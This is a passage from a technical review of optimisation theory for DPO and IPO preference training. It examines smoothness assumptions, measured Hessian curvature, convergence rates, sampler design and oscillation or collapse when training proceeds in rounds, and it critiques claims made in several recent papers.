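Attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, and the bound on its Lipschitz constant grows with the norm of the inputs and the length of the sequence, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers the restriction to bounded inputs harmless in practice because the set of possible inputs is finite, which is right for a model with fixed weights. But DPO or IPO training can change the vectors that represent the tokens, so a bound that holds at the first step may fail later.

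Most language models also normalise vectors before each attention layer, which limits the size of the inputs as long as the learned scaling factors stay bounded. The normalisation is itself steep near zero. If it divides by √(m + 10⁻⁵), where m is the mean square of the vector's entries, the slope reaches about 316.

### What a bounded region guarantees

DPO and IPO are both L-smooth when the weights stay in a closed ball, the dataset is finite, and every operation in the network has continuous second derivatives. For each pair, ‖∇h‖ and ‖∇²h‖ are then continuous on a closed and bounded set, so each has a maximum. The largest maxima over all pairs serve as G and M. The margins are bounded too, and these bounds together make both losses L-smooth on the ball.

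The proof does not show how large L is. Let h be a product of 32 weights, a crude model of a network with 32 layers. If every weight equals 1, then ‖∇h‖² = 32 and the first DPO term is 0.08 at β = 0.1. If the region allows weights up to 2, ‖∇h‖² can reach 1.5 × 10²⁰ and the first term 3.7 × 10¹⁷. The step size 1/L would then be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and training would make almost no progress. Real networks have normalisation and skip connections, so they need not behave like this product, but a constant that covers every point of a large region must still be large enough for the worst point.

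Training may also leave the region. The margins have a maximum on any bounded region, so with one-sided labels the DPO loss stays above some positive value there. A run whose loss approaches zero must therefore eventually leave every bounded region.

### What papers assume

The most explicit assumptions concern the score f_θ(x, y) in a softmax over whole responses. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, ask which pairs of responses are most worth labelling for DPO. They restrict the weights to a compact convex set and bound the score by α₀ and its first three derivatives by α₁, α₂ and α₃. The normalising constant of the softmax cancels in h, which gives G = 2α₁ and M = 2α₂. The DPO bound becomes

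L ≤ β²α₁² + 2βα₂.

If the reference policy satisfies the same bound on scores, |h| is at most 4α₀, which also bounds the margin for IPO. The compactness argument justifies these assumptions for a network with smooth activations, but it does not give the constants' values. Han and colleagues ran synthetic experiments with tabular and log-linear policies that satisfy the theory exactly. They describe the theoretical model as only an approximation for their GPT-2-large experiment.

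*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) bounds the scores in a similar way but uses the Hessian for the opposite purpose, to show that the loss curves upwards enough to identify the right weights. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped, its lower bound on the Hessian is

γβ²(1 − 2ε) · average of ∇h∇hᵀ − 2βα₂I, where γ = 1/(2 + e^(−4βα₀) + e^(4βα₀)).

At β = 0.1, γ is 0.018 for α₀ = 10 and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for α₀ = 100. A generous limit on the scores therefore makes this lower bound on DPO's curvature useless, although it does no harm to an upper bound. When the model has more weights than the dataset has pairs, the average of ∇h∇hᵀ also has zero curvature in some directions, and the bound is negative in those directions unless α₂ = 0. Han and colleagues avoid part of this problem by restricting the weights to directions that can be identified from comparisons.

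*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which proposes a DPO loss for mislabelled pairs, also relies on bounded features and parameters to prove smoothness. The proof treats the loss as a function of a vector w that acts on the features, and assumes that the policy's preference probabilities are already correct. It therefore applies to fitting w, but does not show that the loss is smooth in a language model's weights.

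Some papers assume smoothness without proving it. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026), which trains language models on combinatorial problems with a preference loss, lists L-smoothness as an assumption and derives the descent inequality from it. Assuming this is mathematically legitimate, but the theorem then applies to a language model only if someone shows separately that the assumption holds.

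Jin and colleagues assume that the expected usefulness of the responses is L-smooth. They argue for local smoothness on the grounds that usefulness is bounded and a KL trust region keeps each new policy close to an earlier one. This does not show that the DPO loss is smooth, because expected usefulness is a different function and closeness between policies does not limit curvature in the weights. In the network with h = θ₁θ₂, for example, every choice of θ₂ gives the reference policy when θ₁ = 0. The KL divergence is zero for all these choices, but the curvature of the DPO loss ranges from zero to infinity.

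In *Proximal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say that DPO and IPO lack a trust region. They add one by clipping the ratio π_θ(y)/π_old(y) to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where π_old is a recent copy of the policy. They conclude that the KL divergence between the two policies is at most about ε²/(1 − ε) if the ratios for responses in the dataset stay within these limits. However, this bound is guaranteed only if the ratios for all possible responses do so.

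Suppose, for instance, that the two responses in a pair keep a probability of 1% each, while the probabilities of two unseen responses move from 49% each to 97% and 1%. Both ratios in the dataset are 1, but the divergence is 0.62, above the claimed limit of 0.05 at ε = 0.2. Clipping the ratio inside the loss may well stabilise training, but it also creates kinks where the clipping begins, so it cannot be the reason the loss is smooth.

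Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, combine DPO training across many users with little data each. They argue that low-rank adapters, weight decay and gradient clipping keep gradients bounded, and they assume smoothness because activations are bounded. Low-rank adapters freeze the original weight matrices and train a small correction to each, the product of two narrow matrices. This product behaves like θ₁θ₂, so the adapters reduce the number of trainable weights without limiting curvature. Bounded activations don't limit curvature either. For example, sin(θ²) always lies between −1 and 1, but its curvature is unbounded.

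Weight decay and clipping together keep the weights bounded. If every step first multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and then adds an update of length at most ηc, their norm never exceeds the larger of its starting value and c/λ. With c = 1 and λ = 0.01, c/λ is 100. Because the weights stay in a ball, the compactness argument gives an L when the activations are smooth. The theorem of Yang, Yuan and Yang also requires the step size to be small in proportion to 1/L, so it would be of little practical use if L were enormous.

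### Gradient clipping

*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assumes that each participant in distributed training has an L-smooth loss. It says that DPO satisfies this if the log-ratio is smooth in the weights and ∇log π is bounded, "or when gradients are clipped". The conditions on the log-ratio and ∇log π match the chain-rule bound, but clipping does not make the loss smooth because it changes only the update.

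Clipping the gradient at 1 has no effect on |x|, which is still not smooth at zero. Zhang and colleagues' proofs for clipped gradient descent also assume the limit on the loss's curvature.

Clipping noisy gradients can also break the standard proof's assumption that the estimated gradient is right on average. Suppose a batch gives a gradient of 10 with probability 0.1 and −0.5 with probability 0.9. The mean is 0.55, but clipping at 1 changes it to −0.35, so the average step goes in the wrong direction.

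In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a few reinforcement learning runs that trained base models with GRPO and a very small adapter diverged despite gradient-norm clipping. Their gradient norms, measured before clipping, had spiked to between 10² and 10¹¹. The training reward of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.59 to 0.01, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K fell from 82% to 40%.

The paper traces the failure to a loss that can grow without limit when rounding errors distort the probability ratio of an unlikely token. Clipping kept the steps short, but one distorted token could still determine their direction. Limiting the loss on such tokens kept the largest gradient norm below 5. The cause is specific to GRPO, and ordinary low-rank adapters were never affected, so the case is weak evidence of how often DPO or IPO would diverge.

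### Measured curvature

Measurements could show how large L is along an actual training run, but very few exist for preference losses. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) estimates the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues of trained models, averaged over 1,000 training samples. It covers only the weights of the final layer, which turns the hidden embedding into logits:

| Training method | Largest eigenvalue | Average of top five | Smallest eigenvalue |
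|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 149.6 | 103.4 | −143.1 |
| SimPO | 158.8 | 98.9 | −106.9 |

The full model's largest curvature on the same samples must be at least as high, and its smallest at least as low, because the full model includes these weights. An eigenvalue of 149.6 would make plain gradient descent unstable at that point for step sizes above about 0.013. This limit does not apply directly to Adam's learning rate, because Adam rescales every coordinate.

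The negative eigenvalue is more informative. If the Hessian is that of the DPO loss, this eigenvalue must come from the curvature of h, because the first chain-rule term, ℓ″(h)∇h∇hᵀ, has no negative eigenvalues. The curvature of h must contribute at least 143 downwards in some direction, nearly as much as the largest upward curvature. At β = 0.1, that would put M above 1,400. An analysis that treats the margin as linear in the weights would miss this contribution.

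*Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) gives a similar warning about ordinary language modelling. SAM is a training method that seeks weights where the loss is flat. In a model with 23.9 million weights, it reached the lowest maximum eigenvalue but a worse validation result than the standard optimiser AdamW, which shows that lower curvature does not by itself make a better model. The paper also cautions against relying only on the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, the counterpart of the first term here.

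*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies SAM only to the output layer and reports consistent gains across models and datasets. Its analysis suggests that lowering the probability of the dispreferred response enlarges errors most along directions of high curvature. Curvature would then matter for the result of training as well as for the step size. The experiments test the method but do not give a value for L.

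No comparable measurement appears to have been published for IPO, or for DPO across a whole large model. One reason is the amount of computation required. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes direct measurement of the largest eigenvalue as prohibitive for large language models. It introduces a measure that needs less computation and tracks it in OLMo-2 models of up to 7 billion parameters during pretraining and then mid-training. A second measure describes how curved one loss is while training minimises another, which could help in studying the move to fine-tuning.

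*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, estimates curvature from small perturbations. It checks this estimate against the true largest eigenvalue only for pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-14m, a very small model, where the two followed each other closely.

Even a good measurement of the curvature might depend on the step size η as well as the loss. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) recounts that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks typically reaches a state in which the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian hovers around 2/η and the loss falls unevenly. That value is 200 at η = 0.01 and 2,000 at η = 0.001. The proofs start from a known L and choose η to suit it, whereas in such runs the curvature adjusts to the chosen η. It is unknown whether DPO or IPO fine-tuning lasts long enough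 to reach this state.

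## What the convergence results establish

Gradient descent on a smooth loss eventually reaches a small gradient, but this does not show how quickly the margins approach their final values. A tabular policy trained on a single labelled pair is simple enough to solve exactly.

### One pair over time

With very small steps, gradient descent follows a continuous path, and its position depends only on t, the number of steps times the step size. The margin h is the difference between two logits plus a constant. Training moves the two logits at equal speed in opposite directions, so for a loss ℓ(h)

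dh/dt = −2ℓ′(h).

For IPO this gives dh/dt = −4(h − 1/(2τ)). Starting from h = 0, the solution is

h(t) = (1/(2τ))(1 − e^(−4t)),

so the distance from the target shrinks exponentially. For DPO, dh/dt = 2βσ(−βh), and the solution satisfies

βh + e^(βh) = 1 + 2β²t.

Once the margin is large, the exponential dominates the left-hand side. The margin then grows like (1/β) log(2β²t), and the loss falls like 1/(2β²t).

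At β = τ = 0.1, dividing the IPO loss by 200 makes both margins start at the same speed:

| Time t | DPO margin | DPO loss | IPO margin | IPO loss, divided by 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.646 | 0.91 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.374 | 4.3 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000 | 29.0 | 0.054 | 5.0 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 10,000 | 52.8 | 0.005 | 5.0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁵ |

In the long run, training DPO ten times as long divides the loss by ten and adds log(10)/β, or 23, to the margin.

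The PL condition explains why DPO converges more slowly than IPO here. For the original IPO loss, half the squared gradient is exactly four times the loss. For DPO, half the squared gradient approaches β² times the square of the loss as the loss goes to zero, so no positive PL constant holds along the whole path. Smoothness does not explain the difference. With the logits as variables, h is linear and ‖∇h‖² is 2. The curvature bounds in the previous section then make the DPO loss 0.005-smooth and the rescaled IPO loss 0.02-smooth, so DPO has the smaller upper bound on curvature.

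Larger steps do not speed up DPO much. With a step size of 1/L, IPO reaches its target in one step. DPO's loss after k such steps is about 1/(4k) for every β, so reaching a loss of 0.001 takes about 250 steps and reaching 0.0001 takes about 2,500. These rates are for plain gradient descent. Adam rescales its steps and can increase the margin much faster than logarithmically.

The slow rate comes from one-sided labels. If only a share p of labellers prefers y_w, DPO approaches its finite optimum exponentially, at a rate of 2β²p(1 − p) once it is close. At β = 0.1, the remaining distance halves every 220 units of time for p = 0.8 and every 3,500 for p = 0.99. On the rescaled loss, IPO's remaining distance to its optimum halves every 35 units of time for any p.

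### Rare responses

With many possible responses, the speed also depends on how often each one occurs in the data. Suppose both responses in every pair come independently from μ. Let e(y) be the difference between the current logit of y and its optimal value, and let ē be the average of e under μ. The slope of the expected IPO loss with respect to the logit of y is then

4μ(y)(e(y) − ē).

The Hessian is therefore 4(diag μ − μμᵀ), where diag μ is the diagonal matrix of sampling probabilities and μμᵀ contains their pairwise products. Chen and colleagues derive half this matrix because their objective is half the expected loss per labelled pair.

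A response's logit moves in proportion to its sampling probability. Suppose one response makes up 10% of the samples and another 0.1%, and all other logits are already correct. Closing 90% of the gap between a logit and its correct value takes about 6 units of time for the common response and about 580 for the rare one. A larger step size would move the rare response's logit faster but could make the logits of common responses overshoot.

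The tabular analysis is too pessimistic for text in one respect. A tabular policy would never learn about most responses because their probabilities are so small, whereas a neural network shares weights between responses and can generalise from common ones to rare ones.

DPO learns rare responses slowly for the same reason, but its curvature also depends on the margin h. Each pair contributes β²σ(βh)σ(−βh) to the curvature, which falls from 0.25β² at h = 0 to 0.0066β² at βh = 5. A sampler can compensate by drawing low-curvature pairs more often.

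### Samplers that speed up DPO

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) analyses such samplers for a tabular policy. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and training starts at the reference policy. In the main theorems, each step uses the exact gradient over all pairs. The error for a pair is the true reward difference minus βh, the difference in implicit rewards.

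If the sampler draws both responses uniformly, the largest error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. This is called linear convergence, because each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the error. Shi and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling cannot guarantee faster than linear convergence. For three responses with rewards 0, 1/3 and 1, there are starting points near the optimum from which the error shrinks no faster than γ^T for some constant γ.

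Their online sampler cancels the uneven curvature. Write x = βh. The curvature of the logistic loss in x is σ′(x) = σ(x)σ(−x), and its inverse has a convenient form:

1/σ′(x) = 2 + e^x + e^(−x)

Uniform sampling supplies the constant 2. To supply the exponentials, the sampler draws one response in proportion to (π/π_ref)^β and the other in proportion to (π_ref/π)^β. Every pair then contributes the same curvature. With the right learning rate, each gradient step becomes a step of Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature and leaves only an error proportional to the square of the previous one. This is quadratic convergence, and the bound becomes 0.611^(2^T − 1):

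| Steps T | Error bound, uniform sampler | Error bound, online sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.0000002 |

With uniform sampling, the bound takes 29 steps to fall as low as the last figure. A version of the sampler that uses the true rewards instead of the implicit ones has a slightly better bound, but in practice nobody knows the true rewards.

The number of steps does not depend on the number of responses, K, because the theorems use a step size that grows with K. Computing an exact gradient still requires all K² pairs.

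The limit on rewards also matters because it keeps every preference probability between 27% and 73%. With two responses and uniform sampling, each step near the optimum multiplies the error by about 1 − 4σ′(d), where d is the reward difference. This factor is 0.21 for d = 1 and 0.97 for d = 5. With one-sided labels, d is infinite and the factor is 1, so convergence is no longer linear. The theorem is therefore consistent with the slow 1/t rate for a single label.

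With noisy gradients, quadratic convergence can last only until the error is about as large as the noise. For noise of scale ν, in units where the bound requires ν < 1/576, the typical error is at most 14ν after about log(1/ν) steps. For ν = 0.001, that is at most 0.014 after six steps. The online sampler also has to reject some pairs whose implicit rewards are far apart.

The noise limit is so strict that, by a rough calculation, estimating the gradient from single yes-or-no labels would take more than half a million comparisons per possible response at every step. Shi and colleagues prove no upper or lower bound for uniform sampling with noise, so the evidence that the online sampler keeps its advantage comes from simulations.

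They adapted the idea to language models by drawing some pairs from the current policy. In the other pairs, one response comes from a distribution that exaggerates the policy's change from π_ref, and the other from a distribution halfway between the two. They approximated both distributions by mixing the models' logits token by token. After three rounds of training, these were the win rates against the reference model on test prompts:

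| Source of the two responses | SafeRLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| The new mixture | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from sampling the current policy. The mixture added 2.4 points on SafeRLHF and 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, where its results had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three random seeds. The same reward model supplied the preference labels and judged the results. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that reward scores alone are not enough, and they did not run public benchmarks.

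### Choosing the pair with the largest error

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, study a simpler strategy in the same tabular setting, which always trains on the single pair with the largest error. They prove that, when each method uses its best learning rate, this strategy takes less than half as many steps as uniform sampling to reduce the overall error by a given factor.

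The factor of two is plausible because, in any list of numbers, the largest squared difference between two entries is at least twice the average squared difference over all pairs. If the loss were quadratic, one step's progress would be proportional to the chosen pair's squared error. Unlike the online sampler, this strategy does not turn linear convergence into quadratic convergence. Finding the worst pair also requires the true rewards and a search over all pairs, and the theorem does not account for either requirement.

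In practice, Huang and colleagues score each pair by the size of its reward difference, according to a reward model, minus the size of its implicit reward difference. Taking the two sizes separately guards against wrong labels. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. The original error measure would be 11.7, which would rank this mislabelled pair near the top, while the practical score is 0.7.

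They used the score to choose 40% of a dataset built from UltraFeedback prompts, then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B IT on it with SimPO. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma, and the Arena-Hard score by 4.7 and 7.1 points. The results are useful evidence for data selection, but they don't test the theorem, because it concerns DPO and the models were trained with SimPO. The score also uses SimPO's implicit reward, because DPO's is zero for every response before training.

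Their experiments with DPO show a smaller benefit. Starting from 10,000 pairs, they added either 10,000 selected pairs with newly generated prompts or 10,000 pairs with more UltraFeedback prompts. Llama scored only 0.4 points higher on Arena-Hard and 0.15 higher on AlpacaEval 2 with the selected pairs than with the UltraFeedback ones.

### What remains for a neural network

For a neural policy, the equation for one pair becomes

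dh/dt = −ℓ′(h)‖∇h‖².

For a tabular policy, ‖∇h‖² is always 2. In a neural network, it changes as the weights change. If it stays above a fixed positive number, IPO's margin still approaches the target exponentially, and DPO's margin still grows without limit. With many preference pairs, this guarantee no longer holds because their gradients can cancel.

Without further conditions, the results establish only that training approaches a stationary point, and even that requires the bounds on ∇h and its derivatives from the previous section. The stationary point may be a poor one. For example, let h = θ₁θ₂ + 1, with training starting at θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, where the margin is zero. Gradient descent with small steps increases h by shrinking both weights equally, and it approaches θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, where h = 1 and the gradient vanishes.

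At τ = 0.1, IPO should have continued to a margin of 5, and DPO should have continued indefinitely. Both losses satisfy the smoothness assumption on the region that training visits, and training reaches a small gradient in both cases, as guaranteed. As with the earlier saddle point, training would eventually escape if it started from a slightly different point.

### Training in rounds

The results so far mostly concern a single optimum. If developers train in rounds, the latest model may generate the next responses and may also become the next reference policy. Each round then has a different optimum, and the policies can fail to converge even if training reaches the optimum in every round.

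Chen and colleagues model this process for IPO. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the procedure: λ is the share of responses that come from the latest policy, and α measures how closely the reference follows that policy. With their inverted parameter converted to τ, the update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α) exp(p(y ≻ μ_t)/τ), where μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0.

Here t counts rounds and π_0 is a fixed source of data. Ordinary IPO with a fixed dataset has α = λ = 0.

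Chen and colleagues prove that the policies converge to a single limit from any starting point if

α + (λ/(2τ))‖P − ½‖ < 1.

P is the table of preference probabilities, and the norm measures how far preferences are from indifference. It is at most (K − 1)/2 for K responses, so any τ above 0.75 is safe with four responses, a fixed reference and data only from the latest policy. Smaller values may also be safe, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

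#### Oscillation

Cyclic preferences can prevent convergence. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1/2 + a. If the policy leans towards A, the next dataset contains many copies of A, and C has the highest win rate against them. The next policy leans towards C, and the one after that towards B.

With uniform π_ref and π_0, the uniform policy is a fixed point. Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable if

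α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

The square root of the left-hand side is the factor by which a small deviation grows in each round. For majorities of 73% and τ = 0.1, the three cases below show how α and λ affect it:

| Reference, α | Share from latest policy, λ | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.12 |

Mixing in fixed data removes the instability, but letting the reference follow the policy brings it back. The proof shows only that small deviations grow, and the evidence for lasting cycles comes from simulations.

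#### Collapse

When preferences have a clear order, training in rounds can instead concentrate the policy on one response. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, the original reference is uniform and τ = 1. The win rates of A and B differ by 0.3, whatever mixture of the two the dataset contains. If the reference stays fixed, the margin is 0.3 after every round, and the policy gives A a probability of 57%.

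If the latest policy becomes the reference each time (α = 1), every round adds another 0.3. A's probability reaches 95% after ten rounds and 99.8% after twenty, and it tends to 100%. Chen and colleagues prove that this collapse occurs for any number of responses if preferences are strongly transitive and the best response has a strict advantage over the second-best.

For α < 1, setting π_{t+1} = π_t in the update gives the limit

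π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/(τ(1 − α))).

Following the latest policy therefore has the same effect on the limit as reducing the penalty weight from τ to τ(1 − α). At α = 0.9, a τ of 1 has the effect of 0.1, and A ends at 95% in the example.

The paper's bound on this partial collapse is less informative. It contains the factor λ(1 − λ), which is zero when all data come from the fixed source or all come from the latest policy. In the example, the policy concentrates equally in both cases, because the win-rate difference does not depend on λ. Chen and colleagues also state the bound for any original reference, but for α < 1 a reference that strongly favours B can keep B ahead. If it favoured B by 20 nats, the limiting margin of 3 would still leave B 17 nats ahead.

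The simulations ran for 3,000 rounds on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses on several attributes. Each preference probability came from two responses' ratings on a randomly chosen attribute. This gave 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with strongly transitive preferences. Larger values of α or λ/τ produced wider oscillations in the cyclic tables and more concentrated policies in the others. The simulations apply the update formula to four responses per prompt and do not train a language model. Choosing attributes at random also creates cycles that a single labeller's preferences might not contain.

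#### How much carries over to DPO

Chen and colleagues report the same qualitative behaviour for DPO. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the DPO optimum does not depend on the sampling distribution, so new data cannot cause oscillation. Updating the reference policy can still cause collapse. With α = 1, each round adds the reward difference divided by β to the margin.

With cyclic preferences, DPO is more sensitive than IPO. If β = τ, a small change in the data near the uniform policy moves DPO's optimal logits four times as far as IPO's. In the cycle with 73% majorities, when the reference is fixed and the data come only from the latest policy, the uniform policy becomes unstable below β = 0.53 for DPO but only below τ = 0.13 for IPO. When β = τ = 0.5, IPO therefore converges, while DPO moves away from the uniform policy.

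### A smooth objective that fails the PL condition

Online IPO can also update the policy after every batch instead of solving each round completely. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence rates for this version. Against a fixed opponent, the objective to minimise is the opponent's win rate plus τKL(π ‖ π_ref). For a softmax policy, this objective is smooth in the logits, but its gradient can be tiny far from the minimum.

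The problem appears with two responses, a uniform reference and people who are indifferent between the responses. The win rate is then constant, and only the KL penalty matters. If s is the difference between the logits and p = σ(s), the slope of the KL divergence in s is

p(1 − p)s.

The divergence is smooth because its curvature never exceeds 1/4. Its minimum is at s = 0. At s = 10 the divergence is 0.693, almost its largest possible value, but the slope is only 0.0005, and at s = 20 the slope is 0.00000004. Because the slope approaches zero while the divergence stays near its maximum, no positive PL constant covers all values of s. At s = 10 the policy produces the less likely response about once in 22,000 samples, so its samples almost never include the comparison that would correct it. Offline IPO avoids this sampling problem if its fixed sampling distribution μ regularly produces both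 responses.

Tiapkin and colleagues therefore assume the PL condition only in a restricted region and use an operation such as clipping to keep the weights there. They measure the most any opponent could gain against the policy. With exact gradients and a step size of 1/(2L), each step multiplies this gain by at most 1 − m/(4L), where m is the PL constant. With noisy gradients, their proof requires batches that grow during training, because the best opponent changes with the policy.

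Both results require τm ≥ G², where G is an upper bound on how fast the response probabilities change with the weights. Even in the example with two responses and indifferent people, τ must be at least 1. Tiapkin and colleagues do not know whether small values of τ make training unstable or the condition comes only from the method of proof. In their simulations on a small artificial game, online IPO's gap sometimes rose during training.

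Adding a second KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself removes the condition. The original reference remains in place, so the extra penalty slows the policy's movement without changing the final equilibrium. The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of recent weights as the second reference.

In the paper's experiment, Gemma 3 4B was trained with Nash Prox, online IPO and online DPO, and a larger Gemma model compared the responses. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons against online IPO and 53.4% against online DPO, and online DPO won 52.8% against online IPO. In the summarisation experiment described earlier, online IPO won about 61% of comparisons against online DPO, so neither of the two is consistently better. The results support the extra penalty as a practical technique, but they do not test the convergence rate, because the models used low-rank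 adapters, for which the paper does not verify the PL condition.
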